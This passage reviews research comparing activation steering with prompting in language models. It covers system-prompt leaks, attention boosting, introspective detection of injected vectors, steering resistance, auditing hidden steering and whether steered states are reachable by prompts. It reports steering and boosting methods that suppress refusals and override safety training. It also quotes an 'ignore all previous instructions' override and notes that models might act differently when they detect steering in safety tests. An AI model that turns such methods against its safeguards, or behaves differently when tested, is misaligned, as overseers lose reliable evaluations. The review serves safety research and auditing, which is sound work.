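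Lin and colleagues give several reasons to work with a base model. Some laboratories can't afford to tune a very large model, and some developers want to estimate how useful a half-trained model will be without tuning each saved version. Tuning can also harm a model's performance. They cite a 13-billion-parameter Llama model whose MMLU score fell from 42.5% to 30.3% after instruction tuning, so a user may prefer the base model for its knowledge.

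These users often have no tuned version of their model to take a vector from. They can compute one from the base model, though a developer testing successive versions would have to check that the vector and its coefficient still work on each. But the developer can use the same few-shot prompt on every version. No study covered here has shown a vector beating such a prompt on a base model, so the prompt should come first, with steering reserved for qualities that good examples fail to bring out.

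## What is gained by keeping the control out of the model's context?

Unlike a written instruction, a steering vector adds no text to the model's context. This could give steering four advantages, even where a prompt changes the behaviour just as well. The model can't quote the vector to the user or object to it as it might to an instruction. The vector also takes up no room in the context, and its strength stays the same as the conversation gets longer.

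### Leaks, reactions and room

A system prompt can leak because the model can copy any text in its context, even if the developer has told it to keep that text private. Some leaks happen without the user asking. For example, when Wu and colleagues placed a ban after the user's message, the ban tended to show up in the model's answers.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models comment on their instructions. They gave eight models incompatible rules, such as "write in present tense" in the system prompt and "write in past tense" in the user's message. Gemma-3-27B remarked on the conflict in 34.3% of its responses and Gemma-4-E4B in 15.2%, while the other six models did so in 0.3% to 6.3%. Depending on the model, 0.1% to 6.9% of responses contained a refusal.

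If a vector had replaced the system prompt, the model would have had no contradiction to comment on. But these conflicts were deliberate, and a model should comment far less often on an instruction that nobody contests. Hiding the instruction is also less useful than it seems. If a model keeps bringing up weddings, users can guess the target. And a vector can't carry the details that a company most wants to hide, such as its refund rules.

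How much room steering saves, as a share of the context window, depends on the model. Lin and colleagues' 1,011-token prompt for base models fills about a quarter of a 4,096-token window but less than 1% of a 128,000-token one. Window size mattered for Llama 2, which couldn't fit the 50 examples that Sharma and Trivedi used for their vectors. On newer models, the saving is seldom a reason to steer, especially since a developer can store the activations for a fixed prompt and reuse them.

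### Fading over a long conversation

Prompted personas drift as conversations grow, and one likely reason is that attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens in the context. If it divided that total evenly, a 50-token instruction would get 10% of the attention in a 500-token context and 0.5% in a 10,000-token one. Real attention is very uneven, so the loss should be smaller, but the instruction still competes with more text as the context grows. A steering vector avoids this competition because the program adds it with the same coefficient at every token.

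Constant steering doesn't guarantee a constant effect, however, because the text in the context also influences the model. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards subjects unrelated to the user's question and had a judge rate the relevance of what it wrote. With the same steering, the average rating was 8.7 when the model started its answer from scratch and 30.4 when it continued a passage that was already on topic. A vector may therefore lose influence in a conversation whose earlier turns conflict with it. If the vector has been applied from the start, the earlier answers should reinforce it instead.

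The closest long-context comparison is Wu and colleagues' test with many rule-breaking examples, where the vector did no better than a ban at the end of the context. A developer may therefore get the same benefit by repeating the instruction near the latest message. But that test used one long prompt, and testing whether a vector stays effective longer than a repeated instruction would require a conversation of dozens of turns.

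### Boosting attention to the instruction

If an instruction fails because the model pays too little attention to it, a developer can leave it in the prompt and increase that attention. Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, do this with a method called Instruction Attention Boosting. The program multiplies the attention on every instruction token by a number M, then rescales all the attention to add up to 1. If the instruction's original share is s, its new share is

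s′ = Ms / (Ms + 1 − s)

With M = 10, a 10% share becomes about 53%. The program does this in every layer and attention head, so the developer only has to choose M and needs no contrast pairs.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against a plain instruction and five ways of building a steering vector. The table gives success rates in per cent. Of the five vectors, it includes only the best for each type of task.

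| Target | No intervention | Best vector | Instruction | Boosted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power or wealth | 16.5 | 58.5 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| Expressing an emotion | 4.3 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 87.0 |
| Less toxic text | 4.0 | 48.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Answering factual questions | 59.0 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.6 | 66.2 | 0.0 | 78.1 |

On the first four targets, the plain instruction beats every vector, and boosting makes a clear difference only for emotion. An answer counted as a success on emotion if a classifier scored the emotion above 0.5, which favours strong expression. Guardieiro and colleagues also tuned M on separate examples but used only one wording of the instruction.

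In the last row, a random vector scored 82.5%, higher than either kind of intervention. The model's refusals seem to break down under many kinds of disturbance, so success on this task is poor evidence of precise control. Boosting's success does show that it can override safety training. In tests with the same harmful requests, boosting damaged fluency much less than stronger vectors did. Guardieiro and colleagues suggest that this is because boosting only changes how much attention the model gives each token and doesn't push activations to unusual values.

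The tests used single requests, so they don't show whether boosting keeps an instruction from fading over a long conversation. By the formula, a fixed M wouldn't fully prevent fading. M = 10 raises a 10% share of attention to 53%, but if the instruction's share fell to 0.5%, the same M would raise it to only 4.8%. Getting back to 53% would take an M of about 220, far above the range of 2 to 20 that Guardieiro and colleagues searched. They mention a concurrent method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention, which suits long conversations better.

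### Strengthening the system prompt

A vector can also control whose instruction the model follows, while the prompt contains the instruction itself. Unlike a vector for lowercase or brevity, this kind could in principle support any rule in the system prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for such a vector in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that needed it most.

When only one of two conflicting rules was present, all eight models tested followed it more than 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one rule and the user's message the other, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% on Llama-3.1-8B to 96% on the most compliant model. Compared with putting both rules in the user's message, moving one into the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less often.

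A system prompt that claimed absolute priority over the user raised compliance by 27 points on gpt-oss-20b but hardly at all on Llama-3.1-8B. As in Wu and colleagues' tests with users who contest a ban, rewriting the prompt isn't enough for a model that follows the user over the system prompt. Training can fix this, however. Gemma-4-31B kept following the system prompt even when the user told it to ignore all previous instructions.

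A linear probe on Llama's activations just before it answered could predict with 97% accuracy which of two conflicting instructions it would follow, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the wording. For steering, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts, such as JSON against plain text, and averaged the four directions. Adding the average at layer 12 raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 39.5% with a coefficient of 5 and to 53.0% with a coefficient of 7. None of the four directions alone raised it above 26%. As in other cases, the direction that best separated the two outcomes was poor for steering, reaching only 15.6%.

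The figures leave out broken responses, which can make compliance look higher than it is. With a different vector, compliance appeared to be 27.6%, although 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. But text can be distorted without being repetitive. In one test, the system prompt asked for the present tense, the user asked for the past tense, and the question was how to save money. With a coefficient of 5, Llama wrote that "you will not be able to find any practical ways" to save money, then listed other things the reader would be unable to do. The tense checker counted this as present tense because it found no past-tense verbs. In another steered answer, the model began with the required "Hello", then claimed it couldn't engage in conversation before giving a short, vague explanation of photosynthesis.

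The best result needed an even higher coefficient, so some of the reported gain may consist of answers like these. Steering also failed almost completely in two of the eight combinations of conflict and side, including the one where the system prompt asked for JSON. The experiment tested the direction on the same four conflicts used to build it, so it doesn't show that one vector can support every system prompt.

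### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

The claim that a model can't object to a vector assumes that the model doesn't notice it. Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, tested this assumption on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He computed a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the activation after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

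A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain its success. The models usually didn't detect weak vectors, and very strong ones made them talk about the concept without detecting anything odd.

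A developer who steers a model would not normally warn it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. The two most capable models he tested did best, and he ran the tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so his results may understate how well current models notice injected concepts.

Two later studies tested whether open models could detect an injection, without requiring them to name the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used a setup much like Lindsey's. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to report injections. The table gives percentages from both studies.

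| Model | Study | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, base | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | about 40 | 42.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8 | 0 |
| Same, with the refusal direction ablated | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, before detection training | Fonseca Rivera and Africa | 7.9 | not reported |
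| Qwen 2.5 32B, after detection training | Fonseca Rivera and Africa | 95.5 | 0 |

The base model's 40% is uninformative because the model claims to detect a thought just as often when there is none. The large rise after ablating the refusal direction suggests that the tuned model often has the relevant information but has learned to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) supports this with experiments mainly on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which denied the injection in its answers even though its later layers contained a clear sign of it. The paper reports that giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives.

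Some apparent detection of injected concepts is an artefact. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it detected a thought, but also when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this problem by injecting a concept at one of ten positions in the prompt and asking the model which one. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and Qwen3-4B chose correctly in 54% of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%. However, they also named a position in 11%, 37% and 12% of trials with no injection. The study used the 300 concepts that each model located best, so typical concepts would be harder to locate.

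It is also unclear what the models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only detect that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise argues that models can notice an anomaly without knowing which concept caused it. This distinction matters less to a developer than to the debate about introspection, since a model that detects only an anomaly could still behave differently.

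In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests, learning to detect steering didn't help models resist it. When steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five models tested gave the wrong answer more often after the training than before. On Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because the trained models stayed fluent at steering strengths that made the original models produce gibberish. The training also cut Gemma's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa still warn against assuming that models can't detect steering in safety tests, because a model could in principle act differently when it does.

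### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Models sometimes recover from steering even when the prompt doesn't mention it. McKenzie and colleagues call this Endogenous Steering Resistance. They asked five models to explain things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them with an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature. In one case, a feature for body positions made Llama-3.3-70B explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and tried again. The judge's score rose from 0 to 75 out of 100, although the new explanation included an irrelevant law of optics.

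Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved after a restart in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, the models did not restart in any of 7,892 trials. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed itself drifting raised its recovery rate to 14.8%, so an instruction can partly counteract a steering vector.

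Reading its own off-topic text is enough to explain why the model restarts, so the recovery doesn't show that it noticed the vector. McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into an unsteered model, which restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. The unsteered model's corrections also succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering.

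Something beyond the presence of on-topic text may help the model stay on topic after a restart. Under continued steering, text that followed a real correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text that followed an ordinary on-topic passage. The words of the correction may simply be a stronger cue than ordinary text. Ablating 26 features linked to self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so these features play some part in recovery.

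For most uses of steering, a recovery rate of 3.8% is a minor problem. McKenzie and colleagues chose vectors unrelated to the question, at strengths that badly disrupted the answer, whereas a vector for a slightly more formal tone gives the model no obvious mistake to correct. McKenzie and colleagues haven't tested whether models also recover from vectors meant to make them safer.

### What users and auditors can't see

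Steering adds no text to the conversation, so a transcript doesn't record it. Users usually can't see a system prompt either, but the developer's logs contain it, and an auditor with the full transcript can read it. In the transcript of Braun and colleagues' Finnair summary, an auditor would find the article and a false, cheerful sentence about it, but nothing to indicate that someone had steered the model toward positive sentiment.

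Asking a model whether it was steered is no substitute for keeping a record of the steering. In another of Lindsey's experiments, he inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations before that reply, it accepted the word as what it had meant to say. Hidden steering can therefore change both what a model writes and how it explains what it wrote.

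An auditor with access to the unmodified model could check how likely that model was to produce the recorded answers. A strong steering vector would leave many words that the unmodified model was unlikely to choose, but the effect of a weak one might be detectable only across thousands of answers. Most outside auditors of commercial systems don't have that access, and users never do.

The developer can solve much of this by logging the vector, layer and coefficient for every answer. These are harder to interpret than a written instruction, so the log also needs a description of the vector's purpose and examples of its effects, including unwanted ones. A simpler safeguard is to keep the instruction in the prompt and use the vector to reinforce it, which also gave the best compliance in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests. The transcript then shows what the developer wanted, but not how strongly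 the vector reinforced it.

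## Are there internal states that no prompt can produce, and does it matter?

Steering can put a model in internal states that may be impossible to reach with a prompt. Prompts might still be able to produce everything the model writes from those states, because different states can lead to the same output. For example, a model can write "Paris" because someone asked for the capital of France or because someone told it to repeat the word, and its activations differ in the two cases.

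### Which outputs a prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied outputs with an idea from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with bringing a system to a desired state. They place a prompt of at most k tokens before a fixed text. The reachable set contains every output that some such prompt makes the model write next, assuming the model always picks its most likely token.

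Their experiments tested single-token outputs. For each passage from Wikitext, they chose a target token and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would produce it. The search could combine any tokens, so the prompts didn't have to make sense. The table gives the results for Falcon-7B.

| Target token | Reached (%) |
|---|---|
| The true next token in the passage | 97.16 |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rates most likely | 89.39 |
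| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46.43 |

The first result covers 5,000 passages, and the figure was also above 97% on Llama-7B and Falcon-40B. It is the least surprising of the three, because a good model already gives the true next token a fairly high probability. The last result is more interesting because some of the least likely tokens became the model's top choice with a prompt of four tokens or fewer, and a token's original rank hardly affected how long the prompt had to be. A better search or a longer prompt might still reach the 54% of targets that this search missed.

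Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some targets are out of reach for short prompts, at least in a single attention layer. The layer's output mixes a contribution from the prompt with one from the fixed text. If the fixed text's contribution points partly away from the target, the prompt has to cancel that part, and each prompt token can cancel only a limited amount. The target is unreachable if

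‖part pointing away from the target‖ > kγ

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the prompt's token vectors. If the part to cancel has length 3 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of five tokens or fewer can reach the target. Because the limit grows with k, the theorem never rules out a target for prompts of every length.

Developers usually care more about what an answer means than about its exact tokens. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent, which might include "It's raining" and "Rain is falling". The paper calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads the model to it with a probability close to 1. It concludes that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings. A skilled user could therefore steer the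 chatbot to any meaning, though its developer could add safeguards that stop it before it reaches an unwanted one.

This conclusion rests on an assumption nearly as strong. Their proof requires that, with the rest of the context fixed, changing one token can produce every possible next output, with a different token for each. That is unlikely to hold for individual tokens, given that Bhargava and colleagues could change up to ten tokens and still missed more than half the targets in their hardest test. For meanings, Soatto and colleagues simply assume a one-to-one correspondence between inputs and outputs. They also use "neural state" to mean the text in the model's context, or a representation of that text, so their result doesn't establish that prompts can produce every activation.

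### Different prompts give different states

The argument about activations begins with a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which states that, with probability 1, two different prompts give different activations at the last token.

To prove this, they fix two prompts, s and s′, and treat the model's weights θ as the variable. Let r be the activation at the last token. The squared distance between the two activations is

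D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The operations in a standard model are smooth enough that D is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For example, the function θ² − 4 is zero only at 2 and −2, and a real number drawn at random will almost surely be neither. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two activations differ, so D can't be zero for all weights. Training starts from random weights, so the two prompts almost surely have different activations at the start. They also prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has probability zero of moving the weights into the set where D is zero. A finite context window allows only a finite number of prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

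"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts from a set of 100,000 and found no two with the same activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two activations were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. The paper also introduces SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens at the first position until one gives the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

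### Why a steered state almost never matches a prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use the same method to ask whether any prompt gives the activation that steering produces. Prompts are countable, meaning that one could in principle list them all, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Almost every position in that space is a gap between them. Suppose steering changes h to h + αv. For another prompt to give the same state, its activation h′ must satisfy

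αv = h′ − h

Prompts can produce only countably many states, so there are only countably many differences h′ − h between those states. A steering vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely equals none of these differences, so adding it to a prompt's state almost surely gives a state that no prompt can produce.

Real steering vectors aren't random, and a difference in means is even computed from prompts' activations. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the distance between the steered and the natural activation as a function of the weights, as Nikolaou and colleagues did, and construct weights for which it isn't zero. Their proof needs at least two prompts on each side of the contrast, with some variety in their lengths and tokens. With one pair, x and y, the claim can fail, because adding the vector to y's own activation gives

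h(y) + [h(x) − h(y)] = h(x)

Adding Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector to the activations of the prompt "Hate", with a coefficient of 1, would give exactly the activations that the prompt "Love" produces at the layer where the vector is added.

An experimenter could also deliberately choose a vector that reproduces another prompt's state. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely ends at the next token. Suppose one prompt has the activations (2, 1) and (1, 3) at two successive tokens, and another has (5, 5) and (2, 2). Adding v = (3, 4) to the first prompt's activations gives (5, 5) at the first token, which matches the second prompt. At the next token, it gives (4, 7), while the second prompt has (2, 2).

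The theorems cover steering that adds a fixed vector at every token. They don't cover methods that compute a new vector for each token, which can reproduce a prompt's activations exactly, as *Steer Like the LLM* showed by comparing prompted and unprompted runs. Activation capping is another partial exception, since it leaves many activations unchanged.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested their claim on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and another that adds an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the models' natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time.

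At that first position, the search compares the steered activation with that of every token in the vocabulary. But SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so it can't find a match at a later position in a longer prompt.

When no token matched, Mishra and colleagues took the nearest one at each position. This usually gave back the original prompt, which the model answered as it would without steering. Even at high coefficients, the original token stayed nearest because the vector hadn't moved the activation closer to any other token.

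A longer prompt might do better, so they also put up to 64 worked examples before each request. Each example paired a harmful request with the steered model's answer to it. They then ran the model without steering on these examples, the test request and its steered answer, and compared its activations on the request and answer with those it has on the same text under steering. On Llama, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added, even though the model refused less often at 32 and 64 examples. On Qwen and Gemma, the distance stayed nearly the same and didn't shrink.

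This suggests that examples and steering overcome refusals in different ways, but the distance could grow even if they worked in the same way. Suppose activations had three numbers, and steering moved (2, 1, 0) to (5, 5, 0), a distance of 5. If the examples made exactly the same push and also added 8 to the third number, because the model now represents a long list of earlier questions, the result would be (5, 5, 8). That is 8 away from the steered activation, compared with 5 for the activation with no examples. Separating the two effects would require measuring how far the examples move the activation along the steering vector.

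In preliminary tests of other kinds of prompt, Mishra and colleagues put a steered answer in the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B to copy it. The model copied the answer word for word, but its activations still differed from those under steering. A prompt can therefore trivially produce the steered text whenever the model will repeat it. But a developer needs one prompt that produces the behaviour on new requests without containing the answers.

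### What exact equality leaves out

The theorem is about whether a prompt can produce exactly the same state as steering, so it applies to a steering coefficient of one billionth as much as to a coefficient of 1. Steering that weak wouldn't change the model's answers in practice, but it would still put the model in a state that almost surely no prompt produces. Unreachability in this sense therefore can't explain why steering changes behaviour.

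Even the same prompt doesn't always produce exactly the same state, because processing several inputs together can introduce small rounding differences in the activations. Mishra and colleagues therefore counted a token as a match if its activation was much closer to the target than the next best token's, instead of requiring a distance of zero. A useful version of the question is whether some prompt comes close enough to give nearly the same probabilities for the next tokens. They leave the study of how close prompts can get to future work.

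They also leave open what happens in quantised models, which store numbers with reduced precision, although their one test of a model with 4-bit weights gave similar results. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise found no matching pairs in models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. But every computer stores numbers with limited precision, so activations are never continuous and the argument from isolated points in a continuous space doesn't strictly apply.

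Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each. That makes 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2^65,536 possible states. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of prompts of n tokens is

128,000ⁿ ≈ 2^(16.97n)

At a length of about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states, so some different prompts must share a state, which the theorem rules out for exact arithmetic. There are also enough prompts to cover every state, including every steered one, but they could all produce states in a tiny part of the space. We therefore can't tell from counting alone whether a prompt can reach a given steered state.

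The count is less favourable to prompts for a sequence of activations, because each further token adds 65,536 bits of state but only about 17 bits of text. A context window of 128,000 tokens allows roughly 2^2,170,000 prompts, while there are about 2^2,228,000 possible sequences of 34 activations, so prompts can produce only a minute fraction of them. But steering also produces only a small subset of these sequences, each determined by a text and a vector, and the count doesn't show whether prompts can produce that subset.

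### Prompts and steering as ways to shift a belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) instead treat prompting and steering as two ways to change a model's degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist". In their account, examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior, which is how strongly the model believes in the concept before any evidence.

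In Bayesian reasoning, evidence and priors add up if one measures belief in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). This leads to the formula

log odds = b + aα + gNᵖ

where α is the steering coefficient, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with neither. The constants a and g set the strength of steering and of the examples, and the power p is below 1 because each further example counts for less.

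With the invented values b = −4, a = 1, g = 1 and p = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach log odds of 0, or a probability of 50%. With a steering coefficient of 2, it needs four, since −4 + 2 + 2 = 0. Raising the coefficient from 2 to 4 while keeping those four examples lifts the probability from 50% to 88%. With no examples, the same increase lifts it from 12% to 50%. The formula therefore predicts that behaviour can change abruptly near a boundary that depends on both the prompt and the vector.

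Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They used five personas, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement, and put up to 128 examples before each question. They fitted the formula's constants on some steering coefficients, then predicted how often the model would give the persona's answer at other coefficients. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.98. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the model switched to each persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

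If this account is right, then for such targets a steering coefficient has the same effect on the answers as a certain number of examples, and a long enough prompt could get the same answers. Mishra and colleagues object that there may be no set of examples that reproduces the model's internal states under steering. Both claims can be true, because Bigelow and colleagues predict answers while Mishra and colleagues compare activations, and many different activations can give the same log odds for a yes-or-no answer.

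The belief account has a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues tested concepts with two sides, used only difference-in-means vectors, and fitted the formula to averages over many questions. Steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini. The formula also failed at large coefficients, and they suggest that strong steering pushes activations out of the region where the model represents belief this simply. This matters more in practice than whether a prompt can reproduce a steered state exactly, because a state far from anything that text produces can damage the output, as it did in the tests of steering coefficients as dials.

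### What trained prefixes can't do

Researchers can also search for prompts that aren't made of words. In prompt tuning and the related method of prefix tuning, they train vectors and place them before the user's text, as if they were the vectors of real tokens. Every ordinary prompt corresponds to one possible set of these vectors, so if no trained prefix could produce a behaviour, no ordinary prompt of the same length could either.

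Trained prefixes have proven limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a single-layer model can fail to learn a dataset in which two examples share a token, however many trained vectors are added. Because of the shared token, a prefix can't separate the two outputs, but fine-tuning the weights can. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a model can learn only a limited amount of new information from a prefix, however long it is. It also shows that the number of items learned grows at most linearly with the prefix's length, which limits the advantage of trained vectors over written prompts.

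These results count against prompts but aren't evidence for steering, because they compare prefixes with weight changes. A single steering vector would also be a poor way to teach a model many new facts.

A Bayesian argument makes it more plausible that steering can do things prompting can't. According to Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, a well-trained model behaves like an ideal Bayesian predictor over its training data, and a prompt works by giving it evidence. Some target tasks can't be reached with any prompt and require changing the weights.

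For example, suppose a predictor is trained on coins whose chance of heads was spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any record of flips leaves it with a belief that has a single peak. No record could produce the belief that the chance of heads is either 20% or 80% and can't be anything in between. If steering changes the prior, as Bigelow and colleagues propose, it might in principle produce such a belief. Their experiments can't show this because they involve only two alternatives, and enough evidence can produce any odds between two alternatives.

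Mishra and colleagues also compared prefix tuning with steering. They trained prefixes of 1 to 15 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B, and none reproduced the steered answers. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because it relies on prompts being countable and trained vectors are continuous. The failure may only mean that the training didn't find the right prefix.

### Does an unreachable state matter?

Whether a prompt can produce a state matters most to researchers who use steering to learn about a model. If a vector makes a model stop refusing, that isn't evidence that a prompt could do the same. The weakness is still real if the model's weights are open, because anyone can steer it, but users of a closed model can only send text. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety tests report steering attacks and prompt attacks separately.

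A developer also can't assume that a behaviour is out of users' reach just because no prompt can produce the steered state. In these tests, text alone often produced the same behaviour through a different internal state.

A similar problem arises when researchers use steering to explain a model. They may find that a direction controls truthfulness and conclude that the model uses it to answer ordinary questions, but the effect could come from a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Researchers can reduce this risk by pushing the activation no further along the vector than real prompts do, which is how Stolfo and colleagues set the coefficient for their format instructions. The resulting activation may still combine normal parts in an unusual way, but it is less likely to be far from every activation that real prompts produce.

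To show that steering can do something no prompt can, a study would have to compare behaviour. It could collect a steered model's answers to one set of requests, search hard for a prompt that reproduces them, and compare the two methods on new requests. Mishra and colleagues took a small step in this direction with GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its results. In their example, GEPA's prompt quoted the opening of the steered answer and told the model to comply, but Llama-3.1-8B still refused. Overcoming refusal is a hard case for prompting, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests however users word them. A harmless target, such as a tone that a vector produces reliably, would better test whether the unreachable states give steering any advantage in ordinary use.
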